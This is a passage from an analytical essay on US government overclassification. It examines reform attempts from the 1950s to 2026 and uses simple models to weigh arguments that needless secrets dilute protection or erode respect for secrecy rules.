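The Joint Security Commission, a 1994 panel on security in the defence and intelligence agencies, proposed replacing Confidential, Secret and Top Secret with a single level. Classifiers would still have had to choose between two degrees of physical protection. The panel mainly wanted to simplify the system and save money, but argued that the change might also reduce classification.

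Under the model, using a single classification level would not lead officials to classify less. The clerk would no longer have to decide how secret the memo should be, but would have the same reasons to stamp it. The government never adopted the scheme, so its effect is untested, but the Moynihan Commission found no evidence that changing the number of levels would reduce the amount of classification.

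A smaller proposal shows how such a change might backfire. A first draft of Clinton's 1995 order abolished the Confidential level, which critics had attacked since 1957. The drafters restored it because the armed services held a great deal of Confidential material and would have had to spend enormous sums on new safes to protect it as Secret, and because the change might have endangered prosecutions under the Espionage Act. The first objection assumes that officials would have moved the Confidential papers up a level rather than declassified them.

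Changing the categories of information eligible for classification has achieved little either. President Carter's 1978 order listed seven categories, partly to reduce the number of original classification decisions, and later orders list nearly the same ones. The officials who drafted Clinton's order considered narrower definitions but could not agree on any. The Commission suggested adding thresholds, so that information about foreign relations would be eligible only if disclosure would impair those relations, but it admitted that people determined to classify would get past any definition.

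Presidents have also changed the rule for doubtful cases. *Managing Secrecy* (Relyea 1998), a report for Congress, describes how Reagan's 1982 order told officials to classify when in doubt, against the trend of the previous thirty years. Clinton's 1995 order told them not to classify if they had significant doubt. A rule like Clinton's could in principle lower L, because an official who leaves a doubtful page unclassified can point to the rule if someone blames her later. Slotkin's and Cohen's accounts suggest that staff don't trust it to protect them. Obama's order had contained the same rule for almost sixteen years when Cohen described what recruits hear on their first day.

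### Making the stamp cost something

A more promising approach is to hold officials accountable for what they classify. Clinton's order for the first time required original classifiers to give a reason for each decision, and it told agencies to rate classifiers partly on how well they managed classified information. But classifiers could meet the first requirement in a few seconds by citing one of the eligible categories, and the Commission thought it did little to stop people from classifying by rote. Most agencies did not extend the performance ratings to derivative classifiers.

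The CIA and the Energy Department went further and required a detailed written justification for each original classification decision. Both told the Commission that this was no great burden, and the Energy Department said it made internal review easier. Neither reported how many decisions the requirement had prevented. If the justifications were easy to write, they may not have deterred much classification. In the example, p × L is 0.1, so the clerk would leave the memo unclassified only if c exceeded a tenth of a day's pay. For effort alone to have that effect, writing the justification would have to take her more than 40 minutes. A five-minute form would work only if someone read it and was prepared to tell her she was wrong.

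Requiring a long justification for every marking would be expensive. If each of 50 million decisions a year took an extra ten minutes, the government would need about 4,000 full-time employees to write the justifications. Requiring them only for new entries in classification guides would be cheaper, because a single entry affects many documents.

Obama's order required every derivative marking to name the person who applied it. The Commission had wanted this because it thought people would consult the classification guide and think harder if they expected their names to stay on a document. In 1997 the CIA, the Treasury and a few other agencies already required names and reported few problems. A name makes the clerk easier to find, but her expected penalty is still almost nothing if nobody checks her markings. In 2024, ISOO inspectors found documents where the line naming the classifier was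 wrong.

Software could push c in either direction. ISOO recommends email tools that supply markings from a stored list, which help users choose accurately and avoid overclassifying. These tools also save effort, and a hurried user will choose Secret if it is the easiest marking to select. At the CFR panel, ISOO's director, Michael Thomas, imagined a word processor that shows the writer how colleagues have classified similar material. If the colleagues overclassify, it would spread their habit to every new user. The old NSC system had the opposite effect because it made the sender stop.

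The other way to change the clerk's decision is to lower L, for example by promising not to punish anyone who leaves a page unclassified in good faith. With p at 0.001 and c at 0.01, the expected penalty would have to fall from 100 days' pay to less than 10. Reformers have mostly not tried to lower it. They have a reason not to, since the penalty also makes people careful with secrets that matter, and an agency would find it hard to reduce needless caution without reducing that care too.

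### The Government Secrecy Act

On 7 May 1997 the four members of Congress who had served on the Commission introduced a bill to put its main ideas into law. The Government Secrecy Act would have limited classification to cases with a demonstrable need to protect national security, and required officials to weigh the benefit of disclosure against that need. In the model's terms, the law would have required the clerk to use the country's threshold instead of her own.

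By June 1998 a Senate committee had strengthened the bill. According to Relyea, the new text required written justifications for derivative as well as original decisions, and moved ISOO into the Executive Office of the President with more power. It also barred the courts from reviewing classification decisions. An agency that lost a dispute with the oversight office could appeal to a review board and then to the president. All enforcement would therefore have stayed inside the executive branch. A clerk who applied the balancing test badly would have been little more likely to face consequences than before, unless the new office inspected much more than the old one did.

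The bill had unusual support, with the Senate's majority and minority leaders both co-sponsoring it, and in July 1998 it was waiting for a vote of the full Senate. Congress never enacted it, and executive orders still set the rules. The bill's failure is evidence about the politics of secrecy, but it doesn't show whether a balancing test would work, because no agency has had to apply this one.

One objection to the bill was that presidents, who have set classification policy since 1940, do so under their own constitutional powers as chief executive and commander in chief, which Congress may not invade. Supporters answered that Congress had already legislated on nuclear secrets and intelligence sources without a constitutional challenge, and that the Supreme Court had suggested in a 1973 majority opinion that Congress could go further. Relyea also recorded the more practical criticism that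 "national security" in the bill meant national defence or foreign relations, terms too broad to restrain anyone.

Reforms are also harder to achieve when they need the agencies' agreement. When Clinton's task force circulated a draft of his order in late 1993, it reportedly met strong opposition from intelligence and defence officials, and Clinton did not sign the order until April 1995. The Security Policy Board, a committee of 35 agencies that Clinton created in 1994, worked by consensus. The Moynihan Commission found that the board's proposals often went no further than the least willing agency would accept, and that agencies had exempted themselves from parts of a directive on protecting classified information. Jennifer Sims, a former State Department and Senate intelligence official, made a similar point to the CFR panel in 2025. The White House can announce a reform, but the agencies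 have to carry it out and can obstruct it. Measures that raise c fall on the agencies' own staff, so agencies have understandably accepted new training courses and lists of categories more readily.

### Reviewing the guides

Obama's order required agencies to examine all their classification guidance within two years and remove obsolete secrets. ISOO told senior officials to treat the review as more than a formality (Aftergood, 2011, *ISOO Spurs Agencies to Perform Classification Review*). In August 2012 ISOO published the results from 25 agencies (Price, 2012, *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases Report on Classification Guidance Reviews*). This was the first such review across the executive branch, though the Energy Department had spent thirteen months on its own review in the mid-1990s. The draft report from that review recommended declassifying several whole topics.

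A guide review is the most efficient reform in the model. It leaves the clerk's incentives alone and changes the instruction she copies, so deleting one needless line prevents every stamp that would have followed from it. The review has to be repeated, because the officials who write new lines have the same incentives as those who wrote the old ones. Twelve years after the results came out, ISOO found faults in eight of nine guides. This suggests that agencies had not kept up even the basic discipline that the review should have taught them. It does not prove that the review failed to remove needless secrets, because the faults were mostly of form, such as a missing signature or classification level.

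ISOO has since tried to make sure that the guides reflect outside decisions. ISOO (2025) clarified how agencies must write exemptions from automatic declassification into them. The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel must approve these exemptions, so if they are recorded properly, the clerk should extend secrecy only where someone outside her agency has agreed to it.

### Challenges from inside

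Formal challenges by readers of classified documents are in principle the easiest form of inspection, because the readers already have the documents and understand the subject, and three million of them see far more pages than ISOO ever will. If they objected to needless markings, the clerk would be more likely to have to defend hers, which would raise c.

Readers, however, have little incentive to challenge a marking. A challenge takes time and may annoy the colleagues who applied the marking. If it succeeds, the benefit goes mostly to other people, since the challenger already has the document and may gain only the ability to send it to someone without a clearance. The order removes the worst risk by banning retribution, but it offers no reward for a challenge.

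In fiscal 2024, the appeals panel received one challenge from an insider and 34 new appeals from outsiders, who cannot see what they are asking for. ISOO's report for that year does not say how many challenges agencies settled themselves, and insiders may resolve many more by talking informally with the author. But if insiders were using the formal procedure widely, and agencies were defending their markings as stubbornly as they do against the public, more than one of their challenges should have reached the panel.

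A successful challenge can affect more than one document because the panel's decisions bind the whole government. Agencies already had to write the panel's precedents into their guides before ISOO introduced new procedures in August 2026. Under those procedures, the panel's staff will explain what each declassification ruling means for the guides, require agencies to confirm that they have made the change, and work with ISOO's inspectors to check. ISOO (2026) also requires agencies to tell the panel about other pending cases that a declassification decision might affect. If agencies comply, one successful challenge could remove a needless line from a guide, along with all its copies. Because the panel decides few appeals a year, the effect will depend on whether it picks cases that settle many others.

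### The latest attempts

In June 2022 the NSC's staff set out to overhaul the rules for both classified and controlled unclassified information. The effort identified some improvements but produced no new policy, and many agencies paused or slowed their work on the programme for controlled unclassified information while they waited for new instructions. Carter Burwell, the declassification board's other vice chair, told the CFR panel that Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, had also meant to address overclassification, but that partisan fights over current and former presidents and classified documents had stopped the momentum.

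Congress has tried to automate some of this work. According to Cohen, it passed a law making the government's chief information officer responsible for one central system to help classify and declassify documents, but officials set the law aside after President Biden signed it. Agencies have instead built a dozen or more separate systems that duplicate much of each other's work. Most of the activity so far has been in declassification, which ends needless secrecy sooner but does not change how clerks classify documents in the first place.

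The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which produces maps and analyses satellite images, is an exception. It told the Public Interest Declassification Board in May 2025 that it had combined its classification guidance into a single guide that staff can search online. This makes the correct marking quicker to find, so a clerk saves less time by copying the usual one. The board's report gives no figures for the guide's effect on classification.

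The board made overclassification and the lack of common standards its priorities for 2025. It gained new members and met eight times in closed session, twice as often as the law requires. But it can only advise, and its work that year did not change officials' incentives to classify. Burwell said the board had operated "skeletally" for years without a budget, and it again asked for stable funding in its annual report.

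The White House has more power to do that. HSToday's *Execute the Mandate* reported that the Trump administration issued its President's Management Agenda, a list of goals for running the government, on 8 December 2025. The goals include ending "censorship and overclassification", according to a summary by ExecutiveGov, a news site on federal management. ClearanceJobs described the agenda as pressing agencies to justify secrecy and stop classifying by default. If agency heads judged their staff partly on restraint, c would rise across the whole government for the first time.

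To do so, they would need to know who was overclassifying and how much. Less than three weeks before the agenda came out, Thomas told the CFR panel that there was no way even to count the derivative decisions that agencies make. He hoped automated tools would eventually provide that count.

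## Whether more secrets mean weaker protection

A needless secret wastes money, because someone has to store it and vet its readers. The Moynihan Commission made the stronger claim that needless secrets leave the real ones less safe. The reasoning behind it, the dilution argument, runs as follows:

1. The resources that protect secrets, such as guards, safes and the attention of staff, do not grow in step with the number of secrets.
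2. Those resources follow the label on a document, so a trivial Secret memo gets the same treatment as a vital Secret report.
3. The most sensitive items therefore get less protection than they need.

Suppose the office that runs the hypothetical Heron radar holds 100 Secret documents. Its security officer has 100 hours a month to check the locks, log who borrows what and question unusual requests. One document explains how to jam the radar, but all 100 carry the same label, so each gets one hour. If 50 of them never needed protection and the Navy releases those, each of the rest gets two hours.

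In general, releasing a fraction f of the documents multiplies the protection of each remaining one by 1 ÷ (1 − f). The gain therefore depends heavily on how much is overclassified, which is disputed. If ISOO's estimates of 1 to 10 percent are right, releasing every needlessly classified document would give each remaining one between 1 and 11 percent more protection. The gain would be tenfold at Rodney McDaniel's estimate of 90 percent.

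The gain also depends on how the Navy uses the freed hours. If it cuts the officer's post to half-time, the officer still has only one hour for the jamming report. The Moynihan Commission listed both better protection for core secrets and lower costs among the benefits of classifying less, but money cut from the budget can't also be spent on protection.

The dilution argument also depends on the officer being unable to rank her documents. If she could rank them, she could spend 50 hours on the jamming report and divide her remaining hours among the other 99. That would protect the report far better than the release would, without releasing anything. So dilution is a reason for less secrecy only to the extent that officials cannot sort secrets by importance inside the system.

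### From an overloaded system to risk management

The Commission opened its case with a forty-year-old description of the classification system as "so overloaded that proper protection of information which should be protected has suffered". According to its footnote, the words come from the Defense Department's Committee on Classified Information, which reported on 8 November 1956 and is known as the Coolidge Committee (1956) after its chairman, Charles Coolidge. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson had set it up to find out how to prevent leaks. Coolidge was a former assistant secretary of defense, and the other four members were retired senior officers. They worked for three months and spoke to about fifty people.

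The committee's own findings give the overload claim only limited support. It commended how the department enforced its rules on physical safeguarding, and thought careless breaches, such as unlocked safes, were "reasonably under control". It worried more about deliberate leaks, which it suspected came from people of considerable rank trying to advance their own armed service. Having fewer secrets would not have stopped those leaks. The committee also had what it considered compelling evidence of harm from trade journals. Some had printed nearly complete specifications of new aircraft and weapons, which the committee thought came from factory visits and talkative company staff. It did not describe any case in which a secret got out because the people guarding it had too many others to guard.

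The committee admitted that nobody could count the leaks that never came to light, which probably included the real espionage. The overload claim could therefore be true, but the committee was relying on its members' judgement.

Later reviews repeated the idea. According to *Major Reviews of the U.S. Secrecy System*, an appendix to the Moynihan Commission's report, the Commission on Government Security warned in 1957 that overclassification was a danger to national security. In 1970 the Defense Science Board task force under Frederick Seitz recommended concentrating protection where it was most worthwhile, on detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques close to design and production, and leaving research and most exploratory development open.

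The best-known argument that more secrets mean weaker protection comes from Justice Potter Stewart. In *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the government's attempt to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Stewart agreed with the decision and wrote in a separate opinion that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified". Taken literally, this means that if every page is stamped Secret, the stamp doesn't help a guard decide which page to watch. Stewart added that cynical or careless people would disregard such a system. He offered these points as practical wisdom for the executive branch, and his opinion made the idea famous but gave no evidence for it.

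The Moynihan Commission made the argument in 1997 by distinguishing risk avoidance, which tries to anticipate every possible loss, from risk management, which concentrates limited resources on the losses that would do the most harm. A Heron official who practised risk avoidance would lock up anything that might conceivably help an enemy, while one who practised risk management would ask what the item is worth, who is trying to get it, how easily they could, and what guarding it costs. The Joint Security Commission had recommended risk management in 1994, but the Moynihan Commission found that it was still mostly an aspiration and that the Security Policy Board had not even agreed on a workable definition of it.

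The Commission concluded that classifiers who give more weight to the benefits of secrecy than to its drawbacks had "weakened protection of the nation's core secrets". Its main evidence was that many people inside the government believed this. They were well placed to know, but the Commission did not check whether agencies with fewer needless secrets had kept their important secrets better.

### What the money shows

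Spending is the only protective resource anyone has tried to measure. The Moynihan Commission put the cost of protecting classified information at over $5.6 billion in 1995, of which the government paid about $2.7 billion and industry more than $2.9 billion. The total excluded the CIA's costs, which were secret, and the industry figure was an extrapolation from 23 companies. A survey by the Aerospace Industries Association, based on 14 large firms, had put industry's costs at $13.8 billion in 1989, nearly five times the 1995 figure.

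At the 2023 hearing of the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, Peters cited a cost of $18 billion a year. That was the government's cost for 2017, which the National Archives' *Information Security Oversight Office Releases FY 2017 Report to the President* (2018) puts at $18.39 billion. FCW's *Why it's time for a major tech overhaul of the classification system* (2018) reported that government spending had almost doubled since 2009. Contractors bring the 2017 total to about $19.9 billion. Elizabeth Goitein told the senators that the director of the Information Security Oversight Office had signalled that he lacked confidence in the figure, and that she thought the true cost was probably much higher.

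If premise 1 is right, spending per secret should fall as secrets multiply. In 1995, the government spent $5.6 billion and recorded 3.5 million classification actions, or $1,600 per action. For fiscal 2016, the Federation of American Scientists (2017) reported costs of $16.89 billion for government and $1.27 billion for industry, and the National Archives counted 55.2 million actions. Spending had roughly tripled while actions had grown nearly sixteenfold, so spending per action fell almost 80 percent, to about $330, and fell further after adjusting for inflation.

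Most of the fall in spending per action could come from the way agencies count rather than from dilution. ISOO's *FY 1997 Report to the President* gives a total of 6.5 million actions, up 13 percent in a year, so the 1996 total must have been about 5.8 million. The government's own spending was roughly $2.7 billion in both 1995 and 1996, so its spending per action dropped from about $770 to about $470 in a single year. Safes and guards surely did not become two-fifths less effective in that time. The ratio can also jump upward, as it did in 2017, when it rose to about $400 with 50 million actions.

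The larger changes since then are also hard to interpret. ISOO reported 23.1 million actions for fiscal 2007, two years before it changed how agencies count electronic documents. John Fitzpatrick, a former ISOO director, told the Senate committee that a reply to a classified email is marked classified even if it adds nothing secret. An exchange of ten such emails can count as ten actions, although it contains one secret and needs little more protection than a single email.

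The spending figures also changed in scope. The 1995 government total left out the CIA, while the 2016 total included $2.38 billion for the intelligence agencies, according to ClearanceJobs. Subtracting the whole $2.38 billion lowers the 2016 ratio to about $290, which makes the fall slightly steeper. Replacing the 1995 industry figure with the aerospace industry's estimate for 1989 would raise the earlier ratio to about $4,700.

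A more basic fault is that the money pays to protect every secret the government holds, including those from earlier years. If agencies created 3.5 million secrets a year and kept each for ten years, they would have 35 million to protect, at $160 each. If they kept each for 25 years, the figure would be $64. Nobody knows how many secrets the government actually holds, so nobody can calculate how much protection the average secret gets.

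The counts allow a rough check on the dilution argument. ISOO's *FY 1987 Report to the President* recorded 11.9 million classification actions, and the annual number had fallen by about 70 percent by 1995. If the argument is right, each new secret should have been better protected in 1995 than in 1987, unless the resources for protection shrank as fast. The Moynihan Commission welcomed the fall but offered no evidence that core secrets had become safer, and it still described their protection as weakened. Old secrets may have kept the system overloaded, or security budgets may have fallen with the end of the Cold War. The counts may also be too poor for the comparison. But anyone who treats the rise in actions after 1995 as evidence of dilution has to explain why the earlier fall did so little to improve protection.

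### Compartments and levels

Officials already rank secrets to some extent. Only 9 percent of classified information was Top Secret in the early 1990s, and the most sensitive items were in compartments. According to the Moynihan Commission, some compartments added little more than a list of names, while others involved extra security for whole buildings, cover stories and deception. The government classified even the existence of the "black" programmes. If a foreign agent's name is in such a compartment, a million needless Secret memos elsewhere may not weaken its protection.

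This objection seriously weakens premise 2, which assumes that protection is spread evenly. But the objection holds only if labels and compartments follow sensitivity, and there is evidence that they sometimes don't. A 1976 CIA monograph, quoted in Unredacted's *Secrecy vs. Disclosure* (2013), describes offices that published reports at the highest level because this gave the reports more status and their senior readers had all the clearances anyway. One office routinely added some codeword material, which belongs in a compartment, so that a fast press on the seventh floor would print its report the same day, a day or so sooner than the ordinary print shop.

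Classification levels can rise even if nobody is seeking status, because a document takes the highest level of anything in it. In fiscal 1987, officials put only 1 percent of their original classification decisions at Top Secret. The 9 percent figure covers all classification from 1990 to 1995, including derivative copies. Copying would raise the Top Secret share, but it can't be held to explain the whole gap, because the two figures cover different years and different kinds of decisions. The Coolidge Committee had already found in 1956 that officials were using Top Secret far more widely than the president's order intended.

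Compartments also cost more than they need to, because each programme manager can set his own rules. A security officer from a large contractor gave the Moynihan Commission a thick bundle of forms that different managers required before his company's staff could join their programmes. Many of the forms covered the same information. A senior Defense Department committee reviewed the department's programmes every year, but it did not always examine what the special security measures cost or whether they were worthwhile.

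Officials want compartments partly because the ordinary system enforces need-to-know poorly. If it were enforced properly, fewer secrets would require a separate list of readers. ISOO found "widespread indifference" to the principle in 1984, and the Joint Security Commission still thought it poorly enforced ten years later. The Moynihan Commission believed that the difficulty of deciding who needs a secret had encouraged officials to invent further restrictions. One such restriction is a marking that forbids readers to pass a document on without permission from the office that wrote it. Nuclear information had thirteen access categories.

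If the Heron office puts the jamming report in an inner room, needless memos piling up outside won't dilute its protection. Dilution returns if staff start bringing in budget papers because a place in the inner room makes them look important. But by 1997 the government had far fewer compartments than in the late 1980s. The dilution argument is therefore most convincing for the middle of the system, the 71 percent of classified information marked Secret, where the label does least to separate the serious from the trivial.

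### Growing budgets and limited attention

Premise 1 is doubtful as far as money is concerned, because the government can spend more on protection as the number of secrets grows, and it has done so. Electronic storage also weakens the premise, since a secure network that holds a million documents does not cost a thousand times as much as one that holds a thousand.

The premise is more plausible for attention. An official can think about each of ten classified documents a day but not each of two hundred classified emails, and spending more on locks doesn't change that. Goitein told the Senate committee that the volume of classified material, together with a loss of respect for the rules, can lead busy officials to cut corners or make mistakes. Fitzpatrick recalled receiving classified emails that only asked whether he wanted to go to lunch. Their testimony makes the mechanism believable, but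 neither gave a figure for how many mistakes it causes.

More money also does not guarantee better protection. In the letter introducing its *Report for Fiscal Year (FY) 2017*, ISOO told the president that the classification system kept expanding but was still hampered by old practices and outdated technology. FCW reported that Mark Bradley, then ISOO's director, warned that "something is going to snap" without reform. If agencies spend the extra billions repeating paper procedures on more networks, each real secret can become less safe even if spending rises as fast as the number of secrets.

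If protection weakens because people have limited attention, the number of secrets in daily use matters more than the number in storage. Stored papers must be locked up and guarded, but they do not distract people who are handling newer ones. The Coolidge Committee took this view of the backlog of classified papers from the Second World War and after, which it did not expect to make a major difference to the safety of current secrets.

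Reducing the backlog of pages awaiting review, which Goitein put at about 600 million, can even draw staff away from protection. A law requires agencies to read old records line by line for nuclear information unless they can certify that the records are highly unlikely to contain any. Not classifying a new memo avoids all this later work, so it is a much easier way to reduce the load. This supports the Moynihan Commission's emphasis on the first decision to classify.

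### Harmless facts that combine

Some information that looks harmless may not be. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, made this case to newspaper editors in April 1948, and the Coolidge Committee printed his speech as an appendix to its report. He said the art of the spy is to put half a dozen innocent-looking facts together and draw a damaging conclusion. He compared secrecy to defence in depth, in which a commander protects a base with several lines of outposts as well as a garrison. On this view, many secrets that seem needless help protect more important ones, and releasing them leaves the important ones more exposed.

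His main example was a 1942 newspaper story about the Battle of Midway. It listed the ships in the Japanese fleet, which would have shown any enemy agent who read it that the United States had broken the Japanese naval code. By luck, Japan did not act on it. The list gave away the secret by itself, so the example shows that an ordinary-looking detail can be very sensitive, but it is not a reason to classify details that matter only in combination.

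The number of facts an agency must hide depends on how they combine. Suppose an enemy could work out Heron's 40-metre limit from the height of the mast, the angle of the beam and a photograph of the site, but only if he had all three. The Navy would need to hide only one of them. Now suppose there are twelve such facts and any three would be enough. The Navy would have to hide ten, because the enemy could work out the limit if a third became public. In general, if any k of n facts are enough, the agency must hide n − k + 1 of them. When many combinations work, the agency has to classify almost every related fact, and a single extra leak can still expose the secret.

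Bush could fairly reply that a single hidden fact may leak. If the enemy needs all three facts and each hidden one has a 10 percent chance of leaking, hiding a second fact cuts the enemy's chance of getting the answer from 10 percent to 1 percent, provided the leaks are independent. But if both facts are in the same files and the same people read them, one spy can take both, and hiding the second adds little protection.

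The Coolidge Committee reached the opposite conclusion to Bush. It told the Defense Department to stop classifying compilations of unclassified facts, because publishing them would probably only save an enemy some time and effort. But the purpose of secrecy is sometimes to gain time. Bush gave the example of Asdic, a method of finding submarines with pulses of sound. He said the Germans lost submarines early in the war because they didn't know about it, and that their ignorance gave the Allies time to build more ships. So the committee's advice is safer for information an enemy could soon collect anyway than for information where a few months' delay matters.

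The argument from combined facts is also hard to limit, because almost any fact could be part of some combination. The Moynihan Commission found that intelligence agencies sometimes classified material from books, newspapers and public broadcasts because they thought it could reveal how their analysts work. In some fields, such as economic analysis, these sources supplied up to 95 percent of the information the agencies collected. In 1986 officials proposed a new category of restricted but unclassified information because they feared adversaries could assemble technical secrets from databases. They quickly dropped the plan after an outcry over government control of commercial databases.

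Dilution and combination can both be real, since classifying a fragment may make one secret a little safer while the work of guarding that fragment takes effort away from protecting others. The case for classifying fragments is strongest when they are few, the enemy cannot get them elsewhere, and an official can name the secret they would reveal together.

### Hiding valuable papers in bulk

Needless secrets might also protect real ones by making them harder to find. Suppose a store holds 1,000 classified documents, only 100 of them sensitive, and a thief has time to photograph 50 at random. On average, he will get 5 sensitive documents. If officials first release the 900 harmless ones, all 50 documents he photographs will be sensitive.

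That tenfold increase could cancel the benefit of having fewer documents to guard. Each remaining document would get ten times the guarding, but each theft would yield ten times as much. Total losses would fall only if the extra guarding cut the number of thefts by more than 90 percent.

The calculation holds only if the thief chooses documents at random, and few thieves would. An employee usually knows which files are valuable. A thief who doesn't know can look for Top Secret stamps and codewords, or run a search if the files are on a computer. If he copies the whole store, he gets all 100 sensitive documents in either case and can sort them later. The owner may also find it harder to notice a missing report among 1,000 papers than among 100. The extra papers therefore help mostly against a stranger who is photographing unsorted paper files in a hurry.

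### Secrets that stayed secret

The Moynihan Commission also gave examples of secrecy that worked. During the Second World War the United States kept its codebreaking programmes secret from Germany and Japan. From the 1950s the Skunk Works, a secret development shop at the aircraft company Lockheed, protected its work on a plane to spy on the Soviet Union, and then its work on several other classified aircraft. The diplomacy that led to President Nixon's visit to China in 1972 stayed secret until it had succeeded.

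These cases fit the idea that governments protect secrets best by concentrating on a few. The president of Skunk Works, Jack Gordon, told the Commission in 1995 that the firm tried to protect its technology without unnecessary costs or rules that hindered its staff. He was describing his own company's practice, and the Commission did not compare it with a similar programme that used heavier security.

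Skunk Works is also a problem for the dilution argument. It began protecting its aircraft in the same decade that the Coolidge Committee called the Defense Department's system overloaded. If overload endangered every secret, Skunk Works should have suffered too. Its record suggests that a small programme with its own security can protect its secrets inside a bad system, which is the argument for compartments. The record does not show what happened to important secrets with only an ordinary Secret stamp.

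A list of successes has two other limits. The Commission noted that most of the more recent wartime successes were still classified, so outsiders cannot tell how typical its examples are. Some apparent successes may also be failures that nobody has discovered. In 1948 Bush cited the wartime atomic bomb project as a secret that had not leaked. He was thinking of America's wartime enemies, but Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, confessed in 1950 to passing its secrets to the Soviet Union.

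A direct test would compare agencies that classify heavily with agencies that classify sparingly, and count how many important secrets each has lost. Neither the Coolidge Committee nor the Moynihan Commission attempted one. It would be hard to do even with full access to the files, because the agencies with the worst protection might be the least likely to know what they had lost.

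## Whether needless secrecy erodes respect for the rules

The erosion argument is that staff who see trivial papers stamped Secret conclude that the stamp means little, and take less care with everything that carries it, including the papers that matter. They become less motivated to protect secrets, whereas in the dilution argument they still want to guard them well but run out of time.

People use this argument to explain carelessness, leaking and spying, which can have very different motives. On the hypothetical Heron programme, an engineer who takes the report on jamming the radar home because the secure room closes at six is being careless. An admiral who tells a reporter about the 40-metre limit, so that the public will know and Congress will pay for a better radar, is leaking. A technician who sells the report to a foreign government for the money is spying. Contempt for classification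 markings could influence one of them a great deal and another not at all.

### Why a reader stops taking care

In The Nation's *The Original Sin Is We Classify Too Much*, Elizabeth Goitein describes how burdensome the rules for handling secrets are. Officials must mark each classified paragraph of every email, move to a secure facility for any conversation that might touch on a secret, and use secure systems even when they are travelling or needed at home. She argues that busy people who cut corners can excuse it to themselves because they know much of the information isn't particularly sensitive.

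Goitein told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that overclassification strains officials' ability "and, in some cases, willingness" to follow the rules. Only the loss of willingness is an erosion of respect. Strained ability is a separate cause, because the burden of the rules would lead tired officials to cut corners even if every secret needed protection.

A small model shows when willingness matters. Suppose the Heron engineer believes that a share s of the Secret papers he handles would do real harm if exposed. Let H be how much he would mind putting a real secret at risk, q the punishment he expects for breaking the rule, and k the trouble of obeying it. He obeys when

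s × H + q > k

For example, H could be 1 day of his pay, q 0.01 days and k 0.05 days, or about 25 minutes' work. If he thinks half the papers are sensitive, sH + q is 0.51, which is more than k, so he goes back to the secure room. If he thinks only one in fifty is sensitive, it is 0.03, which is less than k, so he puts the report in his bag. He stops taking care when s falls below (k − q) ÷ H, which is one in 25 here.

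A reader will obey if the expected punishment q is larger than k, even if he thinks little of the stamp. And if he judges each paper by reading it, he will be careless with the lunch emails but careful with the jamming report, so his contempt for the stamp will do no harm. The erosion argument therefore holds only if readers rely more on the stamp than on the contents and are unlikely to be caught.

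This argument is also in tension with the usual explanation of overclassification, which is that officials classify harmless material because they fear punishment. The same fear should make them careful with classified documents. The argument and the explanation can both be true if officials are more likely to be caught failing to mark a document than mishandling a marked one. An unmarked email stays in the files under its author's name, while a report taken home for a night usually leaves no trace.

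A former intelligence officer wrote in The Bulwark's *The Practical Perils of Overclassification* that maps naming Baghdad's routes were technically classified, although every journalist and Iraqi knew the most dangerous road by its American name and some Iraqi police centres had the maps on their walls. Everyone in the field kept classified papers in a trouser pocket, he wrote, despite strict rules on carrying them. Yet he disciplined subordinates for mishandling information, even by accident, and his airmen worried so much about losing their clearances that they hid their troubles from their families. These are one man's recollections, but they show that people can handle classified material casually and still fear the classification system.

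### Signs of a casual attitude

The Moynihan Commission quoted the Coolidge Committee's 1956 finding that the mass of classified papers had produced a "casual attitude toward classified information, at least on the part of many". This is an early official version of the argument that needless secrecy erodes respect for the rules. But the Coolidge Committee thought careless breaches were reasonably under control, and it did not show that this attitude had caused the Defense Department to lose any secrets.

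In September 1996, the Moynihan Commission's staff looked at about 100 classified documents at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. Nearly every intelligence report among them still carried a marking that President Clinton's order had abolished well over a year earlier. The NSA had put off updating its computers because it expected more changes and wanted to pay for them all at once. Elsewhere, officials who disliked an order sometimes waited for the next president to replace it. Frequent changes can make staff lose respect for the rules, even if nothing is classified needlessly.

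Officials may also fail to follow classification rules because they don't know them well, not because they have lost respect for them. ClearanceJobs reported that the inspector general of the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, found that the agency's classifiers didn't know enough about their responsibilities.

The best recent evidence on handling comes from the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025), which summarises seven investigations from 2021 to 2024. Defense Department staff had used unapproved messaging and video apps for official work, although senior leaders had repeatedly reminded them about information security. Some did so at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic because they lacked the equipment to work from home. Others chose an app because they mistakenly thought it would protect the information.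 Neither reason involves contempt for secrecy, and the rules they broke also cover unclassified information.

The inspector general asked the department's intelligence and security office to assess how common the practice was across the department. The office offered a smaller assessment and two questions in a future data request. By September 2025, the department had not carried out 22 of the 48 recommendations from the seven investigations, including two about giving staff suitable equipment.

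### Experiments with warnings and alarms

Nobody seems to have tested whether needless classification makes people respect secrecy rules less. The closest experiments concern computer warnings and hospital alarms, which people take less seriously when most of them turn out not to matter.

People notice a computer security warning less the more often they see it, according to brain data, eye tracking and a field study in BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018). *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023), a research review, describes a brain-imaging study in which the brain's response weakened by the second showing and kept weakening with each repetition. Attention recovered after people had gone some time without seeing the warning.

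Psychologists call this weakening habituation. The erosion argument also depends on generalization, the carry-over of habituation to new but similar things, because the engineer has to extend his indifference from lunch emails to a jamming report he has never seen. In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) tested for generalization in an online experiment. They got people used to a frequent notification unrelated to security, then showed them a single security warning. People paid less attention to the warning and were less likely to follow it. The researchers attributed this to generalization and ruled out fatigue. The effect was stronger the more the warning looked like the notification.

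This is the strongest experimental support for the erosion argument, because a lunch email and a jamming report can carry the same Secret marking. It also suggests a remedy without declassification. Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025) reduced the carry-over from notifications to warnings by making warnings look or work differently. They did so in two field experiments and one brain-imaging experiment, reported in *The Fog of Warnings*, a later article with the same main title. A compartment with its own codeword and signing-in procedure may have a similar effect. If so, erosion should be worst among ordinary Secret papers, where dilution is also most plausible.

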